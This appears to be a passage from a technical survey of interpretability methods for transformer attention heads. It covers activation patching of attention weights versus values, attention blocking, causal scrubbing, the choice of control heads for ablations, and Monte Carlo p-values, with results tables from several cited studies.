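Patching between a source prompt and a target prompt can also split one head's output. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses a key patch and a value patch. The key patch recomputes one head's attention scores to the image tokens from the target's query and the source's keys, leaving the values unchanged. The value patch keeps the target's attention weights and replaces the values. Since a head's output is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_jv_jW_O$, combining $a$ from one run with $v$ from another gives the same two-by-two grid as before.

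Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, filled in that grid for four language models. Their prompts contained a set of instructions, for example to cook vegan food, and a retrieved document that either agreed with the instructions or conflicted with them, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. They measured how far the model preferred valid answers to invalid ones, in log-probability. Then they took the attention output from the run with the agreeing document and inserted it into the run with the conflicting document, at a point early in the answer. They did this with weights and values together, then with each alone:

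| Model | Both (change in preference) | Values only | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 68.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 64.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 82.6% | 8.5% |

The two single patches leave between 9% and 23% of the full effect unexplained. This remainder is the interaction, and here it is too small to change which component has the larger share. Even if all of it is assigned to the attention weights, the values still account for at least 65% of the effect. The interaction can also be negative. When Jiang and colleagues patched only the contributions from the retrieved document, the two single effects in Qwen3-14B added up to 111% of the joint effect.

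In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M strings with different numbers of two symbols, in four arrangements, and identified the heads through which the counts affected the answer. They then patched the QK or the OV side of representative heads and scored how closely the patch reproduced the full effect, with 1 for a perfect match. In three arrangements the OV side scored 0.88, 0.92 and 0.85, against 0.35, 0.12 and 0.18 for the QK side. In the fourth, neither side clearly dominated, with QK scoring 0.72 and OV 0.61. These two scores add up to 1.33, so they can't be shares of one effect. They show only that patching either side reproduces much of it.

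Patching shows which circuit carries the difference between two prompts, and a weight shuffle can't show that because it uses no second prompt. If patching the attention weights alone accounts for only 12% of an effect, the QK circuit may still be important. When a head attends to the same token in both prompts, swapping its attention patterns changes nothing, but the head may be useless without its QK circuit.

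Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, selected heads by what they write but disabled them by changing where they look. They were looking for heads that find a fact in a long text when the question shares no words with it. They scored each head by how far its OV output from the relevant passage raised the logit of the correct answer. To disable a head, they replaced only its query vector with an average one, so that just its attention changed. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. With 50 heads chosen by attention alone, under an otherwise identical scoring rule, the overlap fell only to 0.148.

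Scoring heads by output was not always better. With 20 heads disabled in Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking did better, leaving an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the output-based ranking.

### Blocking attention to the matching token

A narrower intervention stops a head from attending to one kind of token. It sets the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which then spreads the lost weight over the remaining tokens. For an induction head, the natural token to block is B in "A B ... A", the one after the earlier match. If blocking B hurts performance as much as removing the head, the head probably contributes to the task mostly by attending to B. Replacing the head's QK weights cannot show this because it changes the head's attention everywhere.

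Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, made this comparison in two models. They ranked heads by an induction score similar to Song and colleagues' and took the top 1% or 3%. In one task, the model sees ten labelled strings of letters and has to label a new one according to whether it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H". Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The blocked tokens were those that followed earlier labels, line breaks and colons. The final colon, for example, could not attend to earlier labels.

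| Model and share of heads | Intact | Heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the heads' usual attention pattern does most of the damage that removing the heads does. In InternLM2-20B, blocking does more damage than removal, which is unexpected if blocking is the milder intervention. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their usual pattern. The softmax is a likely cause, because it makes a blocked head attend somewhere else, so the head keeps copying at full strength from the wrong tokens. A removed head contributes its average output, which is closer to no output.

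*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing several edits to eight copying heads in five models, on prompts that begin with a mixture of useful and irrelevant text. One edit masks the heads' attention to that opening text, so the softmax redistributes the weight. Another deletes only what the heads write from the opening text and leaves the other attention weights unchanged. Masking changed the correct answer's logit by only −0.026 to −0.145, so in this setting the heads' reading of the opening text contributed little to the answer. To test whether GPT-2 small's induction heads need B, without side effects from the softmax, an experimenter should also run the deletion.

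### Idealised attention patterns

None of these interventions tests whether a verbal description of a head's attention is right. For that, the experimenter can write the description down as a pattern and put it in place of the real one. Scherlis and colleagues did this for two-layer transformers without MLPs, in the replication that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version, kept its OV circuit, and compared the model's loss, its average prediction error, with the loss after removing the head altogether:

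$$\text{recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so "attends to the previous token" almost completely describes the head's QK circuit. For the induction head, Scherlis used a pattern that attends to the first token in the text and to exact matches of the form "A B ... A", which recovered about 65%. Letting the pattern also match two preceding tokens, as in "A B C ... A B", recovered another 10%. Describing the induction head as "attends to the token after the last match" therefore leaves out about a third of the loss difference due to its attention.

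This matters for shuffles among induction heads. Two heads may both score highly on random repeated tokens and still differ in that remaining third, and a test made of random repeated tokens will barely detect the difference.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) extends the idea to whole models. It derives short programs that approximate individual heads' attention patterns, then replaces the real patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. Up to 30–40% of heads could be replaced without significantly degrading performance. For comparison, the paper also gives heads programs from the wrong functional category, which is similar to the shuffle outside, and sets heads to zero. The main perplexity test is lenient because it uses the same data from which the programs were derived.

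### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also uses shuffling, but it shuffles inputs and leaves every head's weights in place. The experimenter writes a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses. Wherever an input to some part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the experimenter replaces that activation with the corresponding one from a randomly chosen other text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well as before, so a rise in loss means the model was using something supposedly irrelevant. A weight shuffle cannot reveal this, since a head with another head's weights still receives input from the real text.

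The method's developers tested it on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They chose positions where induction is especially helpful, and identified two induction heads and one previous-token head. The model's loss on these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed the two induction heads an unrelated text. The percentages below are the shares of that 0.053 difference that each hypothesis recovered, first with the substitution applied to the induction heads' queries, keys or values alone, then to all three.

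| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, plus the real outputs of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
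| The third hypothesis, with three first-layer heads treated in the queries as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come from the previous-token head. This account does badly, mainly because the queries depend on more than the identity of the current token. They rely on the output of several first-layer heads that attend mostly to the current token or to copies of it. The hypothesis that recovered 91% is less satisfying than its score suggests, because it left half of the first layer running as normal and so specified little about what those heads do.

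In the table's row for the standard account, the separate losses of 49, 21 and 10 points add up to 80, but the joint loss is 65. The product of the recovered fractions, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, is close to the observed 0.35, and the same calculation is accurate to within two points in every row. This is the pattern to expect if queries, keys and values each scale the head's usefulness by some factor, though five related hypotheses about one small model are weak evidence for a rule. An experimenter who fills in the two-by-two grid for GPT-2 small should check whether the effects multiply there too. If they do, the interaction disappears on a log scale and each circuit has a single factor of its own.

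## Which heads should serve as the control group?

Each way of choosing control heads for a shuffle, an ablation or a patch rules out a different explanation for a drop in performance.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads from any layer | Editing any heads in this number would do as much damage | The claimed heads may sit in layers where every head matters more |
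| Random heads, with the same number from each layer as the claimed set | The damage comes from the layers and not from these particular heads | The claimed heads may write larger outputs than their neighbours |
| Heads with outputs of about the same size | Removing any vector that large would disturb later layers | Very few heads may match |
| Another randomly chosen head's output, put in the claimed head's place | The damage comes from a gap that later layers never met in training | The substitute may do harm of its own |

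### Random and layer-matched heads in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) compares five heads in GPT-2 small with both random and layer-matched heads on a short copying task. Each prompt has four different common English words, each a single token, followed by a full stop and the first three words again. The model should continue with the fourth word.

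Huang generated 200 prompts and split them into two halves before measuring any head. Huang used the discovery half only to choose heads and the held-out half only to measure them. Without this split, the top five of the 144 heads would look better than they are, because measurement noise helped put them at the top.

Huang set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. A fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability. On the discovery half, the five largest falls came from heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out half, zeroing one of these five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce a typical probability of 0.44 to about 0.29.

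Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 layer-matched sets, each with three other heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. No set of either kind reached 0.412. The procedure gave a similar result on DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, though with a different set of five heads. The table shows mean falls in nats, with the 5th to 95th percentile range of the control sets in brackets.

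| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Claimed heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

About one in six of the random sets would include at least one of the five claimed heads. Sets drawn only from the other 139 heads in GPT-2 small would average about 0.015 nats, roughly half the reported 0.029. The layer-matched sets left out the claimed heads and still averaged 0.051, so heads in layers 0, 1 and 11 matter more to this task than heads elsewhere. Both controls average so far below the claimed heads' 0.412 that the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion here.

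The ranking of the 144 heads barely changed between the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), which shows that 100 prompts are enough to measure a head precisely. Because both halves use the same template and pool of words, this doesn't show that the same heads would matter on longer or more varied copying tasks.

Both controls average the effects of single heads. Huang sampled these from the 144 effects already recorded, so 1,000 draws needed no extra computing, but the experiment never removed five heads together. In GPT-2 small, removing heads together can do much more damage than their separate effects suggest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing previous-token head 4.11 destroyed 1.9% of the model's gain on repeated random blocks, and that removing 24 related heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. An average of single-head effects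 would miss this. A shuffle edits ten heads at once, so its control should too.

The last two rows of the table concern task specificity. None of Huang's five heads is on Song and colleagues' lists of previous-token and induction heads, and four are in the first two layers, whose output every later layer reads. Removing them might make GPT-2 small worse at everything. Huang therefore measured the same ablations on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, and subtracted that damage from the damage to copying. This left only 0.139 of the 0.412 nats, so the ablations did about 0.273 nats of damage on addition.

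Random heads do at least as well as the claimed heads fairly often (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting regardless of the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. On DistilGPT2, the claimed heads passed the same test (p = 0.001). Addition, the only second task Huang tried, is an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right and typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.06%. The subtraction therefore uses changes in how strongly the model favors answers it never gave.

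Accuracy would have hidden most of this. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on addition, so its accuracy there could not fall. It scored 99.5% on copying, where accuracy falls only if the damage is large enough to put another word first. A fall in probability from 0.44 to 0.29 may leave the right word on top. Log-probability changes in both cases.

Huang also found an error that control groups would be unlikely to expose. To remove one head, a hook (code that changes an activation during the run) should zero that head's block of 64 numbers before the shared output matrix mixes the twelve heads' results. The error is to zero the same 64 positions in the attention layer's output, which seems natural but deletes 64 coordinates of the whole layer's update.

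Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top fives had no head in common. Huang found the faulty version in existing code. Control heads would go through the same faulty hook as the claimed ones, so the comparison could look sound. Huang recommends testing before the experiment that the hook zeroes one head's block and changes nothing else. For weight swaps, the whole-head shuffle serves the same purpose because it should have no effect.

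### Heads from the same layers

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) on prompts containing a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model's loss was 12.40 nats lower on the second block than on the first. Replacing all five heads' outputs with their averages at once eliminated 60.8% of this gain. Doing the same to five layer-matched random sets of heads eliminated a median of 0.5% and at most 1.4%. Replacing the induction heads' outputs raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, so general damage can't explain the result.

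Layer-matched controls do not always have such small effects. Removing the 24 related heads, leaving out 4.11 and the induction heads, destroyed 13.5% of the gain against a control median of 5.6%, but removing one of the five control sets destroyed 36.1%. Perhaps that set included heads that matter for copying. An experimenter who drew only that set would conclude that removing the related heads did unusually little damage.

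Much of a head group's effect can come from the layers its heads are in. In Pythia-160m, which has as many heads as GPT-2 small, random sets of 25 heads destroyed a median of 6.9% of the gain when drawn from any layer and 27.4% when matched to the claimed group's layers. The claimed group of 25 destroyed 86.2%, far more than either control, but a group that destroyed 25% would look important compared with the first control but not the second.

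Controls from layer 0 are especially unreliable. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested small sets of heads in three models of about a billion active parameters, and compared each set with ten random sets from the same layers. For the task of continuing an ordered sequence, such as days or months, all five claimed heads in OLMo 1B were in layer 0. Removing them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero, while removing five other heads from layer 0 cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. This is the floor problem again, because accuracy could not fall below zero to show a larger difference.

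Control results varied even more in Pythia 1B on the same task. In the first run, the loss was 38 points for the claimed heads and 3.4 for a single control set, which made the claimed heads look eleven times as damaging. With ten control sets, the average control loss was 21.0 points, and results ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of one. This reduced the ratio to 1.8.

Xu attributes the problem to layer 0, where the model does essential processing of its input, so removing any five heads there is destructive. This explanation fits OLMo, but it fits Pythia less well because Pythia's five claimed heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the problem evidently extends above layer 0. On a different task, completing a range of years with a later year, removing Pythia's claimed heads in layers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11 lowered performance by 69 points, while removing any of the ten control sets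 had essentially no effect.

Layer 0 can sometimes supply good controls. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), reports that removing four of the 16 heads in one model's layer 0 reduced accuracy on a probe task from 0.843 to 0.151. Removing four other heads from that layer left accuracy at 0.847, and removing a random set left it at 0.831. Removing all 16 reduced it to 0.129, only slightly lower than removing the first four. The spread across a few random draws is enough to show whether layer 0 is suitable in a given model.

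### Heads of the same size

Two heads in one layer can write vectors of very different lengths, and removing a long vector may disturb later layers whatever it contains. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) examined this in Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The study took layer 26, froze its weights, and trained a small interface around it to control a simulated robot that handles cubes. The system succeeded in 63.3% of 30 episodes. Setting head 26.28 to zero lowered the success rate to 10.0%.

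Bektursun chose head 26.28 because it attends strongly to matching words in English text. The first control was 26.5, a head in the same layer that scores low on this behavior. Further controls were the three heads closest to 26.28 on some measure of size.

| Control heads in layer 26 | Mean drop (points) | Claimed head's drop divided by control's |
|---|---|---|
| 26.5, low score for matching words | 16.7 | 3.2 |
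| 26.5, 26.8, 26.19, closest in length of output | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| 26.18, 26.22, 26.25, closest in size of output weights | 45.6 | 1.2 |

Bektursun suggests that the size of a head's output weights partly predicts the damage from removing it, because two of the three heads with output weights similar to 26.28's, 26.18 and 26.25, did more damage than 26.28 when removed. The evidence for this is weak. A regression across all 32 heads in the layer, using weight size, output length and two other properties, explained only 15% of the variation in damage, and weight size was not a significant predictor (p = 0.75). The three similar heads are also a tiny sample, and two of them happened to be among the most damaging in the layer.

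Head 26.28's rank in the whole layer, fourth of 32, is a safer measure. Even the 3.2 ratio was high by chance. When Bektursun trained the system from five random seeds and repeated the comparison with head 26.5, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20.

Matching heads by weight size has another weakness, because a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ are not unique. Doubling $W_O$ and halving $W_V$ doubles the size of the head's output weights without changing what it does. The length of the vector that a head writes on the test prompts and the size of the product $W_{OV}$ don't have this problem, but GPT-2 small has only twelve heads per layer, so close matches on either will be scarce. Removing each head in a layer in turn and plotting the damage against output length uses all the data and avoids having to choose three neighbours.

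### Another head's output in the same place

The experimenter can also replace the claimed head's output with another head's, instead of editing the other heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses this as a check in 12 models, including GPT-2 small. The paper compares induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, to find which matter more when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. The main experiments replace each head's output with its average, and the checks replace it with the output of a randomly chosen different head or with zeros. The paper concludes that the function-vector heads matter more, and this result held for all three replacements.

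The replacement avoids the gap that zeroing leaves, but it also adds something. Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ are in the same layer and write $o_a$ and $o_b$ at some position. Putting $b$'s output in $a$'s place changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta = o_b - o_a,$$

which is the effect of zeroing $a$ plus the effect of writing $o_b$ a second time. A drop in performance could come from either part. Keeping $a$ and adding the second copy of $b$ shows how much harm the copy does alone.

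Within a layer, replacing $a$'s output with $b$'s is the same as moving all of $b$'s weights into $a$'s slot. Across layers the two edits differ, because the moved weights compute a new output at $a$'s layer, while the copied output is the one $b$ computed at its own layer. The "shuffle outside" baseline of Song and colleagues changes less than either edit, because it replaces only one circuit of each head.

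Yin and Steinhardt also showed that comparing against random heads can make a group of heads look more important than it is. Removing the top induction heads hurt accuracy in learning from examples more than removing random heads did. But function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so the two groups can overlap. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. The extra loss had come mostly from heads with both roles. GPT-2 small is well below that size, and in the smallest model they studied the two kinds of head had similar effects, so the numbers may not carry over, but the precaution of separating out heads with both roles still applies.

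### When the controls disagree

Control sets that contain some of the claimed heads, or heads that do the same job, should be ruled out first. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Removing layer-matched controls destroyed 90.5%, and removing random sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed 2.9%. The two controls gave such different results because the group includes more than half the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads, so the study filled out each layer-matched set with 222 heads from the group itself. The 90.5% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing ordinary heads. The random sets match the group in size but not in layer, so the evidence for this group is weaker than the gap between 97.1% and 2.9% suggests.

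Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran into the same shortage. They studied heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They compared removing these heads with removing the same number of others from each layer:

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without the claimed heads | Accuracy without the control heads |
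|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The 512 claimed heads made up most of some late layers. For those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the lowest-scoring heads as controls and accepted some overlap. In a layer where 60% of the heads are claimed, the control also has to cover 60%, so at least 20% of the layer's heads belong to both sets. Overlap makes the two sets more alike, so the real difference may be larger than the measured 9.6 points. Choosing the lowest scorers could have the opposite effect, since those heads are no longer a random sample.

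Sometimes editing the control heads is destructive even when few of them belong to the group being tested. In GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, editing a group of 32 heads destroyed 101.3% of the gain, so the model predicted the second block slightly worse than the first. Editing layer-matched random heads destroyed 97.1%, though only 2 of the 32 heads in each set came from the group, and editing random heads from any layer destroyed 63.5%. The study points to the model's unusual residual stream, in which a single dimension holds 43% of the variance, and treats GPT-Neo as a caveat. The group looks more special compared with random heads from any layer than with layer-matched heads, but neither comparison can support a claim about it. A milder edit, or editing fewer heads at a time, might provide a usable comparison.

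A set of heads can also pass one control and fail another by chance. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. For each set, it drew 20 random sets matched on layer and another 20 matched on both layer and how much attention the heads pay to the image. One claimed set beat all 20 of the more closely matched controls but not all 20 of the layer-matched ones. If closer matching makes a control harder to beat, one would expect the reverse. With only 20 draws, this result may not mean much, because a set that truly ranks at the 95th percentile beats all 20 random sets about a third of the time. For two of its settings, the study rightly raised the number of layer-matched draws to 250.

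Ratios make small differences between controls look large. In one of Xu's tests, the claimed heads produced a drop of 18 points and the controls a drop of 0.5, a ratio of 34. The controls' standard deviation was 5.1, so another ten draws could easily have given a ratio of 9, or no meaningful ratio at all. It is more informative to report both drops and the spread of the controls.

If the controls are sound and still disagree after many draws, the right one to use depends on the exact claim. To support "Head 5.5 matters for copying", the head only needs to beat random heads from anywhere in the model. To support "Head 5.5 matters because it is an induction head", it also has to beat other heads from layer 5, preferably ones with outputs of similar length. If a set of heads beats random heads from the whole model but loses to heads from the same layer, the result supports a claim about the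 layer. The experimenter should choose the deciding control before the first run, because with four to choose from, there is a good chance that one will make the result look good.

Song and colleagues test in the opposite direction. They claim that shuffling QK matrices among induction heads does *little* damage, so a destructive control makes their claim easier to support. Donors from the same layer as the head they replace make the test stricter, because they still read the residual stream of their own layer. GPT-2 small has few such donors. Of the 12 heads in layer 5, four are listed induction heads and two are listed previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues also classify 5.9 as an induction head, which leaves five possible donors for the four listed induction heads.

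There are still 252,000 layer-matched sets of ten, but any two of them share at least three of their four layer 5 heads, so the draws are less varied than that number suggests. Also running donors from any layer adds little work. If the same-layer donors do as little damage as the shuffle among the induction heads, then QK matrices in these layers are broadly interchangeable on this task, largely regardless of whether they come from induction heads.

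## How is a result compared statistically with the null?

The experimenter edits many sets of control heads, records the damage each edit does, and checks where the damage from editing the claimed heads ranks among these results. The control results form the null distribution, which shows what to expect under the null hypothesis that the claimed heads are no more special than heads picked at random from the same pool.

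### The p-value and its floor

Suppose the experimenter draws $B$ control sets and $k$ of them do at least as much damage as the claimed set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones appear because the claimed set also counts as a draw. If the null hypothesis is true, that set is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$ and first or second with probability $2/(B+1)$.

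None of Huang's 1,000 random sets matched the five claimed heads in GPT-2 small, so $p=1/1{,}001$, which rounds to the reported 0.001. This is the smallest p-value that 1,000 draws can give, so it would be the same whether the claimed heads beat the best random set narrowly or by a factor of ten. For task specificity, 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well as the claimed heads, which gives the reported $p=78/1{,}001\approx0.078$.

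| Control sets drawn | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2,879 | 0.00035 |

Many researchers use $k/B$ instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a cutoff of 0.05, a result counts as significant under $k/B$ when $k$ is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. $k/B$ can also equal zero, and corrections for multiple tests leave a zero unchanged. In the paper's genetics example, a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each should expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect.

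Comparisons based on only a few random draws are weak. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) examined claims that a few heads in two chat models carry social bias, and compared the claimed heads with ten layer-matched random sets per model. The unaltered models gave unfair answers at rates of 0.762 and 0.708. With random sets removed, the rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. If the study had used a single control set, a claimed set that scored 0.70 could have looked effective against a control at 1.000 or ineffective against one at 0.641. Ten draws show how wide the range is, but they are too few for a rank-based p-value to reach 0.05.

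More draws usually help, but not always, as the title of *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) states. With 19 draws, the claimed set passes at 0.05 if it beats all of them. With 38 draws it still has to beat all of them, because $2/39$ is just above 0.05. A set that truly beats 98% of controls therefore passes 68% of the time with 19 draws but only 46% with 38. With 39 draws, the set can lose to one control and still pass, so its pass rate rises to 82%. Using 99 or 999 draws avoids this problem.

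For a shuffled-head experiment, the count must be reversed, because Song and colleagues claim that shuffling within the list does *little* damage. Here $k$ is the number of outside donor sets that do no more damage than the claimed heads do as donors for one another. The experimenter should average each donor set's score over the same number of random assignments to slots, or the claimed set's score will be less noisy than the others. Song and colleagues don't state whether they drew more than one outside set. If they drew only one, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, however far apart the two histograms look.

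### How many controls exist

Testing all 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to $0.05/144\approx0.00035$. Reaching this cutoff requires at least 2,879 draws if none of them match the head, and at least 5,759 if one does.

For single heads, however, those draws can't come from the other heads, because there are only 143. Even the most damaging head in GPT-2 small gets a p-value of $1/144\approx0.007$, twenty times the corrected cutoff. Compared only with the other eleven heads in its layer, it gets $1/12\approx0.083$, which isn't significant even without a correction. Bektursun's robot-control head, the fourth most damaging of 32 in its layer, has a p-value of $4/32=0.125$. A corrected test of a single head needs a null that varies something else, such as the labels on the data.

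Sets of heads are far more numerous. There are

$$\binom{144}{5}=481{,}008{,}528$$

ways to choose five heads from GPT-2 small. Layer matching cuts this down drastically. A set matched to Huang's five heads takes three of the nine other heads in layer 0 and one of the eleven others in each of layers 1 and 11:

$$\binom{9}{3}\times 11\times 11=84\times121=10{,}164.$$

The 10,164 possible sets of five heads are few enough to test them all. Huang's complete run on GPT-2 small, which included several hundred single-head ablations, took about 200 seconds on an Apple M5 processor, so ablating every set should take about an hour. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 0.0001, with no random sampling error. If the experimenter samples instead, some sets will be drawn more than once. Phipson and Smyth showed that the formula then slightly overstates the p-value, by about 2% at 0.05 when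 there are 1,000 alternatives. The error becomes serious only when there are far fewer alternatives, and testing them all is then easy. For instance, a list of seven heads has only 1,854 permutations that move every head.

### What is random here

The p-value compares Huang's five heads with heads picked at random. Since the five were not chosen at random, doing better than random selection is only a modest result.

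The draws vary only which heads the experimenter edits, while the trained model and the prompts stay the same. A p-value of 0.001 therefore applies only to one copy of GPT-2 small on 100 particular prompts. It supports no inference about a retrained copy, a larger model or a different kind of text, however many draws are added. Huang reran the analysis and got byte-identical result files, which is a good check on the code but adds no evidence about the heads.

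Other calculations treat the prompts or the models as random. Huang also resampled the held-out prompts 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474 nats around the claimed heads' effect of 0.412. That interval reflects uncertainty about the prompts within one template, but not about the choice of controls. Alam compared the altered and unaltered models question by question on the same 80 questions, which also treats the questions as random. A tiny p-value from this kind of test doesn't show whether ten other heads would have had the same effect. To generalise over models, the experimenter has to repeat the whole experiment on several trained models and count the models as the sample.

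### Choosing and testing heads on the same data

Noise inflates the five largest of 144 measured effects, sometimes by a lot. If no head had any effect and the measurement noise were normally distributed, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. The problem is worse when the control statistic is an average of the same single-head measurements, as in Huang's study, because the top five then have the highest average of all 481,008,528 possible sets of five by construction. The p-value is therefore as small as it can be, even for pure noise. On fresh prompts, the same five heads would average around zero, in the middle of the controls. Huang guards against this by splitting the prompts in half, but did not try other splits, so it is unclear how often the same five heads would rank highest.

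*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses separate prompts for its final comparison with 200 control sets. The controls come from the same layers as the selected copying heads and match them on six measured features. Replacing the selected heads in a 160-million-parameter model changed its score by 1.092, while the controls' effects ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The p-value is about 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 draws. The gap between 1.092 and the largest control effect is much stronger evidence than the p-value, and a report should give both.

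Small effects often vanish on new data. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a model that explains its own answer uses the information that produced the answer. On the data used to settle the design, erasing a direction in Llama-3.2-1B's residual stream had an effect of 0.0018, with a 95% interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the held-out test data the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. Without a test set, a researcher would have published the first result, which was probably chance because Eftekharizadeh had not chosen the direction for its effect.

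Song and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they selected heads by attention patterns and weights, not by the damage from swapping them, and tested on newly generated sequences. But both sets of sequences consist of repeated random tokens, so the test data are new only in a narrow sense.

### Rerunning the whole search

Testing on held-out prompts removes the advantage a selected head gets from noise, but it doesn't correct for a search that would produce an impressive result on any data or model. A null over heads doesn't correct for this either, because it compares the head chosen by the search with unselected heads. The experimenter has to rerun the whole search, including selection, on scrambled labels or a randomised model to measure how well it does when there is nothing to find.

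*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, it flagged some as responding to the emotions in the pictures. The paper proposes running an interpretability method on many randomised versions of a network and using the formula above, with $k$ as the number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one.

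The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers evidently pass on enough information about the words for a probe to use. In a task about parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

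A fully randomised network is a poor null for a copying experiment. GPT-2 small with random weights can't copy, so swapping its heads wouldn't make its copying worse, and any real effect would exceed this null. Scrambling the labels gives a more demanding null, as Eftekharizadeh's main experiment showed. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. This hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions in the residual stream that encoded which option the hint named, erased them, and measured how far the model's explanation shifted.

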